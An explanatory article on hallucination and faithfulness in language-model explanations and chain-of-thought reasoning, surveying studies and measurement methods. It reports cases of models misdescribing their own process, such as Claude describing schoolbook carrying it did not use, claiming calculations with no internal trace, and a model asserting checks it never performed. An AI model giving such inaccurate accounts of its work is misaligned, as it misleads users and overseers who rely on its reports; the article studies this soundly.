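# Hallucination in explanations written by language models, and whether chain-of-thought prompting makes it worse

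## What an explanation from a language model is and the ways it can be wrong

A large language model is a computer program that generates text; chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. When asked a question, a model often gives reasons with its answer, even if no one requested them. Those reasons can contain invented facts, conflict with each other or with the answer, or misstate what led the model to the answer. Researchers call a false or unsupported statement in generated text a hallucination. Since 2022, developers have increasingly had models write out their reasoning step by step before answering. This helps on hard problems, but it also produces much more text, which may contain more hallucinations. Whether it does depends heavily on definitions, because "hallucination", "faithful" and "worse" each have more than one meaning in the research literature.

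### How a model produces an explanation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a special token that means "stop". In a conversation, the software joins all the earlier messages, including the model's own, into one long text, and the model continues that text (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023, *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*).

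When a user asks "how did you get that?", the model has no log of its computation to consult, so it continues a text that now contains its answer and a request for reasons. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a displayed rationale "generated text, not necessarily a transcript of hidden computation". *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that models lack access to the internal processes behind their outputs, which makes real introspection unlikely. That is probably slightly too strong. In a transformer, the type of network behind most current models, later tokens draw on numerical states that the network computed at earlier ones, so some information about the original computation is still available. But ordinary training does little to make explanations report that information accurately.

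A language model can explain its answer by describing a method it didn't use, even for simple addition. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku internally added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations written by people, but had to develop its own method of adding without writing out steps.

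The model generates invented facts by the same token-by-token procedure, since it must always produce a next token. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) call "plausible falsehoods" hallucinations, and show mathematically that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none.

### Explanations after the answer and before it

A post-hoc explanation is one that the model writes after giving its answer. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that it writes before answering. Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT produce both kinds of explanation while judging whether film reviews were positive. The model scored the importance of each word either before or after giving its verdict. The order matters because a chain of thought can influence the answer that follows it, while a post-hoc explanation comes too late to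 do so and can itself be influenced by the answer.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The chain of thought squares the legs and adds the results (25 + 144 = 169), takes the square root to get a third side of 13 cm, and adds 5 + 12 + 13 to get 30 cm. By the time the model writes "30", the 13 is part of its input.

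The term "chain-of-thought prompting" comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They put eight worked examples, each with its steps written out, into the prompt before the real question. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, this more than doubled the performance of the largest GPT and PaLM models. When the steps came after the answer, the model they tested did about as well as with no steps. Writing a row of dots before the answer did not help either, so the benefit depended on writing the steps themselves before the answer, not just on generating more tokens.

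Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that chain-of-thought prompting can work without worked examples. They added only the sentence "Let's think step by step". They ran the model once to generate the reasoning, then again on the question, the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get the answer. Accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K but fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. This was an early sign that the technique helps with calculation more reliably than with knowledge.

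Many current models, called reasoning models, need no such instruction because training has taught them to write a long chain of thought before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) is an influential public account of this training. The company trained a first version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, in which the model generated many attempts and training made the rewarded ones more likely. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer were inside the right tags, but not on the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew steadily longer.

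That reward did not directly favour true steps, or steps that reflected the network's actual computation. It favoured true steps indirectly, since a false step in a maths problem tends to spoil the answer. R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek-AI later added a separate reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. A chain of thought can therefore be readable because of a training choice that has nothing to do with accuracy.

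The effect of prompting is easier to isolate than the effect of training, because a researcher can add or remove a prompt while keeping the model fixed. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one means comparing two sets of weights, often trained on different data. Yu and colleagues note that providers show users the full chain of thought, a summary, or neither.

A chain of thought can appear before the answer and still be a rationalisation, if the network's answer is in effect fixed before it writes any steps. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes "CoT-as-computation", where the steps help produce the answer, from "CoT-as-rationalisation", where they have no causal role.

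### The separate ways an explanation can fail

Factuality is whether the statements in a text are true. Support by a source is narrower. If the task is to answer from a supplied document, a true statement that the document doesn't support still fails. Researchers often call this kind of support "faithfulness" too, meaning faithfulness to the document, which causes confusion. From here on, faithfulness means only whether an explanation reflects what determined the model's answer.

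A reader can find a self-contradiction in an explanation without any outside evidence. Barez and colleagues describe a chain for the triangle problem in which the model gives the third side, the hypotenuse, as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to reach the correct perimeter. The model doesn't mention the change in its written steps, so they also fail to account for the answer.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that it depends partly on the reader. For example, technical language in a medical explanation may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning.

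An explanation can be true without being faithful to what produced the answer, or the reverse. Suppose someone asks a model whether Mercury or Venus is hotter, and it always answers correctly that Venus is. The reason it writes down can vary, and so can what actually determined its answer.

| What settled the answer | It writes: "Venus, because its thick carbon dioxide atmosphere traps heat" | It writes: "Venus, because it is closer to the Sun than Mercury" |
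|---|---|---|
| The reason it wrote down | True and faithful | False but faithful |
| The user's remark, "I'm fairly sure it's Venus" | True but unfaithful | False and unfaithful |

The two cells in each column contain the same words. A reader who knows some astronomy can reject the right-hand column, but nobody can tell the upper row from the lower one by reading them. The rows differ because in the lower one the model would have answered "Mercury" if the user had named Mercury. Tests of faithfulness try to detect this kind of difference by changing the question.

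Claude's account of 36 + 59 is correct as arithmetic but false as a report of what the network did, so it belongs with the true but unfaithful explanations. It is simplest to treat a false report of the network's workings as a problem of faithfulness and to keep factuality for claims about the world. Anthropic also reports a faithful case, in which Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 and the researchers could see the intermediate step inside the network. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation that the researchers found no trace of.

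A false but faithful explanation is in some ways the most useful kind of failure. Suppose the model had reasoned that the nearer planet must be hotter and had answered "Mercury". The answer would be wrong, but the explanation would show exactly where the mistake was. A true but unfaithful explanation doesn't show how the model reached its answer, and it will mislead anyone who uses it to predict what the model does next. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with its reasons. They suggest that the worst case may be reasons that convince the judge but do not reflect the model's reasoning. An explanation can mislead without any intention to do so, and Yu and colleagues reserve the word "deception" for cases with evidence of goal-directed concealment or strategic misrepresentation.

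Researchers disagree about how much an explanation may leave out and still be faithful. Barez and colleagues set four requirements. Each step must matter to the conclusion, so that replacing it with its negation would change the result. The conclusion must depend on the steps. The explanation must disclose every critical cause. The reasoning must be sound by ordinary standards. Barez and colleagues are inconsistent about soundness. They say it is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but then call all four requirements jointly necessary. Soundness is better left out, because requiring it makes a faithful account of bad reasoning impossible by definition.

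The main disagreement is over what an explanation must disclose. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a written explanation compresses the underlying process and should not be expected to list every influence. On this view, a chain of thought that fails to mention a hint in the prompt may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Barez and colleagues also accept that an explanation need not put every computation into words, so the dispute is over which omissions are critical. If the user's remark alone determined the answer "Venus", omitting it makes the explanation unfaithful. If the model was already likely to answer "Venus" and the remark only made that more likely, the case is much less clear. Jacovi and Goldberg would treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which seems right for cases like that one.

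They also warn against asking people to rate faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) identifies the lack of "ground truth explanations" to compare against as the basic obstacle to measuring faithfulness, so researchers rely on indirect tests.

### What "worse" could mean

The claim that step-by-step reasoning makes hallucination worse could mean any of five things:

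- The model gives more wrong final answers.
- The text contains more false statements.
- A larger share of the statements in the text are false.
- Readers find the errors harder to spot.
- The explanation is less faithful to what determined the answer.

Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for the others. Suppose a short explanation has four statements, one of them false, and a long one has twenty, three of them false. The long one has three times as many false statements, but a smaller share of its statements are false (15% rather than 25%). Which figure matters depends on how the explanation is used. Someone who copies the whole text into a report gets more errors from the long version, but someone who picks one statement at random is less likely to get a false one from it.

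The final answer can also be right while the text around it gets worse. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led a model to correct answers on maths problems and found only two with faulty reasoning, so in that setting a right answer was a good sign that the steps were right too. This may not hold for questions about history or medicine, where a model can recall the correct answer and surround it with invented detail.

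### Four rates from the same hundred questions

Even wrong final answers can be counted in several ways, because a model can abstain, for example by writing "I don't know". In an invented example, a model is asked the same 100 factual questions twice. With short reasoning, it gets 40 right and 15 wrong, and leaves 45 unanswered. With long reasoning, it gets 45 right and 40 wrong, and leaves 15 unanswered.

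| Rate | Calculation | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 40% | 45% |
| Hallucination ratio | wrong ÷ all questions | 15% | 40% |
| Error rate among attempts | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 27% | 47% |
| Omniscience hallucination rate | wrong ÷ (wrong + unanswered) | 25% | 73% |

With longer reasoning, the model abstained 30 fewer times and gave 5 more right answers and 25 more wrong ones. Longer reasoning therefore improved accuracy but also nearly tripled hallucination. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025), the source of the term hallucination ratio, attributes much of the change measured in real models to this kind of shift in willingness to answer.

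Whether long reasoning is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, long reasoning lowers the score (right minus wrong) from 25 to 5. Long reasoning is better only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than a fifth of the benefit from a right one. That may be true for pub trivia, but it is unlikely to be true for drug doses.

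The last rate in the table is named after Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of 6,000 factual questions from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. They call it the "hallucination rate" and include partly correct answers in the denominator. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. This is useful, but the rate can rise when a model learns more. Suppose the model in the example turned 30 of its 45 abstentions into right answers and made no new mistakes. It would have 70 right, 15 wrong and 15 unanswered. Its hallucination ratio would stay at 15% and its error rate among attempts would fall to 18%, but its Omniscience hallucination rate would double to 50%.

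Real scores show the same effect. In the original test, Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%, or about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revision that dropped questions that had become easy for most models, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score, right minus wrong, of 67. That implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, roughly a quarter of GPT-5's number. But the model failed to answer only 21 of every 100 questions correctly, so its hallucination rate by this definition is still about 57% (12 out of 21), compared with 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

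## Invented facts in explanations

A model can invent facts in an explanation even when the prompt contains everything it needs. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, showed this with four early models: OPT, GPT-3, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002. Their prompts included worked examples with short explanations, either before or after the answer. They tested the models on 250 examples from each of three datasets.

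SYNTH was a set of artificial puzzles. In one, the model read that Danielle is a student and that Mary hangs out with Danielle, along with similar facts about other people, and had to say who hangs out with a student. AdvHotpot questions required combining two paragraphs, which were given alongside two decoy paragraphs. In E-SNLI, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

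Ye and Durrett scored the explanations for factuality, meaning whether the supplied text supported them, and consistency, meaning whether they led to the answer the model gave. On SYNTH, a program did the scoring and counted an explanation as supported only if both of its sentences matched sentences in the puzzle. For the other datasets, they read InstructGPT's explanations themselves. They scored e-SNLI only for consistency because its explanations often rely on common sense that the text doesn't state.

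| Model and dataset | Supported by the text: explanation before / after answer | Consistent with the answer: explanation before / after answer |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, SYNTH | 77.2% / 64.0% | 47.2% / 81.2% |
| GPT-3, SYNTH | 59.2% / 52.4% | 64.8% / 83.2% |
| InstructGPT, SYNTH | 72.8% / 51.6% | 64.8% / 95.2% |
| text-davinci-002, SYNTH | 91.6% / 83.2% | 85.2% / 96.4% |
| InstructGPT, AdvHotpot | 79.6% / 69.2% | 91.2% / 82.0% |
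| InstructGPT, e-SNLI | not scored | not scored / 98.8% |

On these tasks, a chain of thought contained fewer invented facts than a post-hoc explanation. In all five comparisons, the text supported more of the explanations written before the answer than of those written after it. On SYNTH, explanations written after the answer were usually consistent with it but were more often false, probably because the model had already committed to a name and then wrote whatever would justify it. Each figure comes from a single set of prompt examples, so the smaller gaps may not mean much, although all the gaps were in the same direction.

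Some of the invented facts were small. In one AdvHotpot question, InstructGPT correctly identified a Japanese artist's best-known manga but said it had 64 chapters, where the text gave 24. The 64 came from a decoy paragraph about a different title.

An unsupported explanation was also a good sign of a wrong answer. When InstructGPT answered SYNTH puzzles before explaining, 89.6% of its responses had either a right answer with a supported explanation or a wrong answer with an unsupported one. Ye and Durrett used this pattern to raise accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. They went through the model's top five candidates and chose the first whose explanation passed the check.

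Explanations have since become much longer. Ye and Durrett's SYNTH explanations had two sentences, while a reasoning model's chain of thought can easily contain 40 separate claims. A single pass or fail for the whole text is therefore no longer very informative. Recent audits in chemistry and medicine have also found many invented facts alongside correct answers, so a correct answer is much weaker evidence of a sound explanation than it was on SYNTH.

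### Checking an explanation claim by claim

The usual way to check a long text is to split it into claims that each state one thing. Take the sentence "Marie Curie, a native of Warsaw, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912." It contains three claims: one about Warsaw, one about the physics prize and one about the chemistry prize. The third is false, because she won the chemistry prize in 1911.

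The checker then looks for evidence on each claim in a supplied document, a reference work or search results, and labels the claim supported, unsupported or unknown. Here it would find support for the first two claims and label the third unsupported, because Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911. Yu and colleagues use "unknown" when the available evidence is not enough to decide, and stress that this label does not count in the claim's favour.

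FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023, split model-written biographies into "atomic facts" and measured the share that Wikipedia supported. SAFE, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024, had a language model write Google searches for each claim and judge whether the results supported it, so it could check topics that no single reference work covers.

CLATTER, a 2025 hallucination checker, has a model reason through the check in stages. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists these as decomposition, attribution, entailment and aggregation. The model splits the text into claims, links each claim to a source, decides whether the source supports it and combines the verdicts. Step-by-step reasoning can therefore help to catch hallucinations as well as produce them.

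In some fields, the final judgment of whether a statement is true doesn't require a language model. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a checker for statements that a molecule contains a particular functional group, a characteristic arrangement of atoms such as a carboxylic acid. The checker uses fixed rules to find these statements and chemistry software to compare them with the molecule's structure.

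### Several scores for the same explanation

Suppose the sentence about Curie is part of an eight-sentence explanation containing 20 claims. The checker finds support for 17 claims, evidence against two, and no conclusive evidence either way on the last one. These last three claims are in different sentences.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with support | 17 ÷ 20 | 85% |
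| Claims with support, leaving out the unknown one | 17 ÷ 19 | 89% |
| Claims that the evidence contradicts | 2 ÷ 20 | 10% |
| Sentences with at least one problem claim | 3 ÷ 8 | 38% |
| Explanations with at least one problem claim | 1 ÷ 1 | 100% |

Someone could report this explanation as 10% wrong, 38% wrong or simply wrong, depending on the unit they use. Many published rates aren't comparable because they use different units.

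Whether a study counts claims or whole explanations matters most when comparing short and long explanations. If every claim independently had an 85% chance of being supported, 61% of three-claim explanations would have no unsupported claims, but only 4% of 20-claim explanations would. Real errors tend to cluster, so the actual drop is probably less steep. Still, a study that counts explanations with any invented fact will tend to find long ones worse, even if the model is just as accurate on each claim.

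Scoring by claim has the opposite weakness, because padding improves the result. Ten more easy, true claims about Curie would raise the score from 85% to 90% (27 out of 30) without removing any errors. The score also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong date lowers it as much as a wrong drug dose.

### Where the check goes wrong

Bad splitting distorts the count. If the checker treats the Curie sentence as one claim, the wrong date makes it reject two true statements as well. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge that flagged a whole reasoning step if any claim in it was wrong, so its error rates are shares of steps and can't be read as shares of false claims. When the same medical reasoning was cut into sentences or fixed-length blocks, the gap between the two models it compared was still 13 to 15 percentage points, so that comparison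 is fairly safe. Splitting too finely also causes trouble, because a claim like "She won it again in 1911" can't be checked unless the splitter fills in who "she" is and what "it" was.

A splitter can also miss claims. One author checked 257 statements that Li and colleagues' rules had picked out and judged that the rules had parsed 249 of them correctly (96.9%). Nobody counted the statements that the rules missed. The share of chains with at least one invented group is therefore probably an underestimate, while the share of claims that are invented could be too high or too low.

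Claims with missing evidence are harder to score. Yu and colleagues point out that failing to find support for a claim in an open search doesn't show that the claim is false. Counting such claims as errors penalises a model for true but obscure statements, but leaving them out rewards it for inventing details that nobody can look up. Reporting the unverified claims separately is better.

*Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) proposes checking, without outside evidence, whether each statement follows from the model's own earlier reasoning. This can catch an unsupported conclusion, but it can't establish whether the statements are true. For example, a model that wrongly dates Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes to 1903 and 1912, instead of 1903 and 1911, can correctly deduce from those dates that the prizes were nine years apart.

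The judge may also make the same mistakes as the model it is checking. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to criticise solutions to graph-colouring puzzles, in which connected points must have different colours. GPT-4 would typically invent a connection between two points of the same colour and reject the colouring. Reasoning models have made the same mistake when solving such puzzles, so a judge like this could easily approve their invented connections or add its own.

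### Invented details of the problem itself

Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, gave six reasoning models 500 graph-colouring puzzles with eight points and four colours. The models were OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta. Each puzzle had a mathematical version and a version about friends who don't want to wear the same colour of shirt, and each model tried each version five times. The prompt listed every connection between points, so the models needed no outside knowledge.

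For nearly all the models, the most common error was declaring a solvable puzzle impossible. Heyman and Zylberberg used programs to search the text behind these errors for connections that the prompt did not contain, then checked the hits by hand. They found such connections for every model whose text was detailed enough to search. The method misses some cases, so the true numbers are probably higher.

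A model can wrongly call a puzzle impossible because it has invented a connection that would make it so. This explains most of the false "impossible" answers from some models, but only a small share from others. On the mathematical version, 33 of DeepSeek-R1's 39 false "impossible" answers would have been right if the connections it invented had existed. The same was true of 15 of 16 for Gemini on the friends version, but only 17 of 143 for Grok at low reasoning effort on the mathematical version.

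Models most often invented a connection between the last two points on the list, numbers 6 and 7, or George and Heather in the friends version. Heyman and Zylberberg then wrote solvable puzzles that lacked this connection and would become impossible with it, and error rates rose for almost every model. This is good evidence that the invented connections contributed to the errors, because the test used only the models' answers and didn't depend on their written reasoning being faithful.

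These models all date from spring 2025 or earlier. Even then, o3-mini at its highest effort setting made only two errors in 5,000 attempts, although it made more on puzzles with 12 points and six colours. With current models, the problem would probably appear only on considerably larger puzzles.

A model can also misstate a question written in ordinary language. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in a medical question, and Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form.

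### Right answers with invented support

Li and colleagues asked models to work out a molecule's structure from a written description, among other tasks. They counted a functional group as invented only if it was absent from the description, the model's answer and the correct answer. In one case, the model Chem-R wrote about nitrogen atoms in its chain of thought, then correctly gave a molecule with no nitrogen.

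Chem-R got 41% of 3,300 molecules exactly right, but about 31% of those correct answers had at least one invented group in their reasoning. The published figures imply that the share for wrong answers was only slightly higher, at about 37%. Unlike with SYNTH, then, checking the answer reveals almost nothing about whether the explanation is true. A correct answer could come with a false explanation because the false statements seldom affected the answer. Chem-R was not unusually bad, since even the most accurate of the four models that Li and colleagues tested invented about 14% of the groups it mentioned.

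Training that rewards only right answers does little to stop a model from inventing facts. After Chem-R's developers trained it on worked chemistry examples, it invented 22.1% of the chemical groups it mentioned. The rate was 22.6% after reinforcement learning on answers alone. Li and colleagues then continued the training but gave credit for a right answer only if the reasoning contained no invented groups. The rate fell to 4.3% with no measurable loss in performance. The new model also wrote its complete answer inside its reasoning more often (22% of chains, up from 14%), so it may partly have learned to choose a molecule early and then describe it.

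A chemist might take an invented group as evidence for the answer. Li and colleagues call this a plausible risk but did not test whether it happens.

The medical results are more worrying because invented support became more common as the answers improved. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate solutions that a stronger DeepSeek model had written for US medical licensing questions. They tested it on 1,273 new questions before and after training. They had an AI judge assess each reasoning step separately, gave it the question and the correct answer, and told it to ignore style and confidence.

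After retraining, the model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, measured by the most common of 64 sampled answers, but the share of steps with a factual error also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%. Even on the 784 questions that the model got right both before and after retraining, the share rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. On one of these questions, the retrained model chose the right option but rejected another because it confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

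The chains became shorter, falling from an average of 8.8 steps to 7.0, so longer reasoning can't be the cause. The likely explanation is that a multiple-choice answer is just one letter, which gives very little information about what the reasoning should contain. A small model can learn to sound like an expert and pick the right letter more often without learning the medicine needed to reason correctly. The stronger model's own reasoning had errors in only 17.3% of its steps.

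The DeepSeek model wrote 4.3% of the training solutions after being shown the correct answer, and had to reason towards it. Removing these solutions and retraining reduced the average rise in errors from 16.0 to 11.8 percentage points on 500 questions. Explanations written to fit a known answer seem particularly harmful as training data, which fits with Ye and Durrett's results.

The judge probably overcounted errors. Two clinical experts independently reviewed 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. They put the error rate at about 23% before training and 36% after it. These rates are well below the judge's, but the experts also found an increase, of about 13 points. The increase was smaller in larger Qwen3 models, and the same training reduced errors in Mistral-7B, which was a much weaker model to begin with.

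### Inventing facts to fit a false premise

In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote questions about RFCs, the public documents that specify how internet protocols work. Facts in this field are unusually easy to look up. Some questions were sound, while others contained about three false statements each. They sorted the questions by how the model responded, then counted the false claims in its chains of thought.

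| Group | Questions | Claims per chain | False claims per chain | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound question, correct answer | 500 | 36.8 | 0.25 | 0.68% |
| Sound question, hallucinated answer | 439 | 52.7 | 6.73 | 12.78% |
| Question with false statements, hallucinated answer | 484 | 38.7 | 7.01 | 18.14% |

These figures show how invented facts accumulate once an answer has gone wrong, but they don't estimate how often reasoning models hallucinate, because Lu and colleagues chose the groups by outcome. In the last group, the model accepted only 26% of the false statements in the question and corrected or rejected the rest, yet its chains contained an average of 5.25 errors of its own. In some cases, the model noticed that a statement in the question was false but then invented further facts to make sense of the question anyway. Only 92 of the 863 questions with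 false statements entered the group in which the model reliably rejected the error.

Lu and colleagues call these hallucinations "meta-cognitive" because they attribute them to the model misjudging what it knows. As evidence, they report that the model re-examined earlier claims about twice as often in chains with hallucinated answers to sound questions as in chains with correct answers (9.3 times against 4.4), and used about twice as many words like "perhaps" and "maybe". They conclude from this that reflection strengthens false beliefs.

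The counts are not enough to support that conclusion. Hard questions could cause both the extra hesitation and the extra errors, and words like "perhaps" are at best an indirect measure of a model's confidence. The finding about false premises is more secure because it depends on comparing the model's claims with the documents, not on guessing what the model believed.

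## Explanations that contradict themselves or the answer

A checker needs a source to find an invented fact but can find a contradiction without one, because two statements that contradict each other can't both be true. There are three kinds of contradiction, and each proves something different.

| Where the contradiction lies | Example | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Within one text | An explanation dates Marie Curie's chemistry prize to 1911 and later to 1912 | At least one of the statements is false |
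| Between an explanation and its answer | The reasoning concludes that Venus is hotter, but the answer is "Mercury" | The conclusion or the answer is wrong, and the written reasoning doesn't account for the answer |
| Between explanations for related questions | A model gives reasons why Venus is hotter than Mercury and, in another conversation, why Mercury is hotter than Venus | At least one answer is wrong, and so is something in the explanation that supports it |

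An explanation can be consistent and still be false. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a prize, for example, never contradicts itself. On Ye and Durrett's SYNTH puzzles, explanations written after the answer were more consistent than chains of thought but less often true. Yu and colleagues therefore record whether the reasoning and answer agree separately from whether either is correct.

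*AbductionBench* (2026) counts a conflict between a later step and an earlier one as a contradiction only if the model never acknowledges or resolves it. Reasoning models often try an idea, reject it and try another, and without this rule a checker would penalise them for fixing their mistakes.

### Contradictions within one text

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, developed a way to provoke, detect and remove contradictions. They had four models write 360 encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 subjects. In one description, ChatGPT wrote that William T. Freeman, a computer vision researcher, was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States.

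To provoke a contradiction, a small program reduced the sentence to a subject, a relation and a value, then deleted the value. The researchers gave ChatGPT the text up to that point and had it write a new sentence filling the gap. This time it gave the year as 1960. A model then read both sentences, explained whether they conflicted and answered yes or no. If the answer was yes, it rewrote the original sentence without the conflicting detail, which in this case left only Freeman's birthplace. The researchers repeated this process three times for each text and deleted any sentence that still produced a contradiction.

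Freeman was born in 1957, so both sentences were wrong. The same was true of 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions. The procedure can't determine which sentence is right, if either is, so it sometimes deletes true information. For example, ChatGPT called the PlayStation 4 the eighth generation of PlayStation consoles, then the fourth. The fourth is correct, but the repaired sentence gave only the release year.

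Mündler and colleagues provoked a contradiction for 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences, 17.7% of ChatGPT's, 19.0% of Llama2-70B-Chat's and 22.9% of Vicuna-13B's. When ChatGPT checked its own text, it found 83% of the contradictions, and 84% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions. The rewriting removed 89.5% of the contradictions. Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model, found only 25% of ChatGPT's contradictions. The method can also catch errors that a search would miss, since annotators could not settle about 35% of ChatGPT's contradictions using Wikipedia or the web.

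These rates measure how unstable the models' claims were, which makes them closer to the third kind of contradiction than to the first. The second sentence was a new attempt at the same position in the description, and a user would never have seen it. The rates therefore don't mean that about a sixth of ChatGPT's sentences contradicted something else in the same description.

Contradictions within a finished response are much rarer in recent large models. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested 25 models on 2,415 questions about images, chosen to provoke bad responses. An AI judge looked for incompatible claims in the final response, ignoring any separate chain of thought. It found them in 0.14% of GPT-5.5's responses with thinking on and 0.75% with thinking off. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.44% and 1.18%. For the very small Qwen3.5-0.8B, the rate was higher with thinking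 on (34.5%) than off (26.9%).

The judge was not very reliable, since only about 54% of the contradictions it flagged in a separate set of human-labelled responses were real. The comparison also favours models with thinking turned off, because they often included their working in the response, and the judge was told to count contradictions within that working as spillage rather than as contradictions. For most of the larger models, thinking therefore probably reduced contradictions in the final response by more than the measured amount.

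### Reasoning that points to a different answer

The reasoning and the answer can disagree whether or not the answer is right. *Beg to Differ* (2025) sorts responses into four groups, according to whether the answer is correct and whether the reasoning supports it. In an example from *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model concluded that the answer to a maths problem was 70, then went through the problem again and gave 777.

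Mismatches between a model's reasoning and its answer are easy to see in multiple-choice questions. *CLARity* (2025) describes three forms in responses to questions from a Chinese legal exam. The model may rule out every option and then choose one anyway, find several options plausible but give only some of them, or name one option as correct and choose another. Mismatches were much more common when the answer was wrong, so they are a useful warning sign. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) found that rewarding a model only for correct answers during training raised accuracy but made its reasoning less consistent with its answers.

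Sometimes the reasoning doesn't lead to any answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 chains of thought in which models had miscounted a list of items. In 434 of them (62%), the number given could not be derived from the visible reasoning. One model reported 36 items in a list of 37 and wrote "I've performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count", but its chain contained no counting. Other chains were cut off, or the model only endorsed a number that had appeared before any counting began, so not all 434 were strict contradictions.

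Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, looked for mismatches in the responses of three newer models to safety evaluations, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The rates depended heavily on the task:

| Model | Open-ended moral questions | Multiple-choice questions about stages of AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.9% | 15.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.0% | 7.0% |

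Each figure comes from about 100 responses and uses a broad definition of inconsistency, which includes reasoning too thin to have produced the answer. Google supplied only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, so some of the 26% may reflect what the summary left out. But the judge missed all five examples of internally contradictory reasoning in a set of 60 test transcripts, so it probably missed some in the actual responses too.

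A mismatch between the reasoning and the answer doesn't show what caused it. The model may have reached the answer in some way it didn't write down, or it may have reasoned as written and slipped when giving the answer. In the second case, the reasoning could be a faithful record up to the last line. Santano also points out that reasoning can fit the answer perfectly and still be a rationalisation.

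### Conflicting explanations for related questions

Researchers found contradictory explanations before ChatGPT was released. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) tested a neural network trained on about 570,000 examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another and explain why. Given the sentence "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair", it correctly judged that the guy is outside in the snow, because "Snowboarding is done outside." When the second sentence was "The guy is outside", it judged that this contradicted the first, because "Snowboarding is not done outside."

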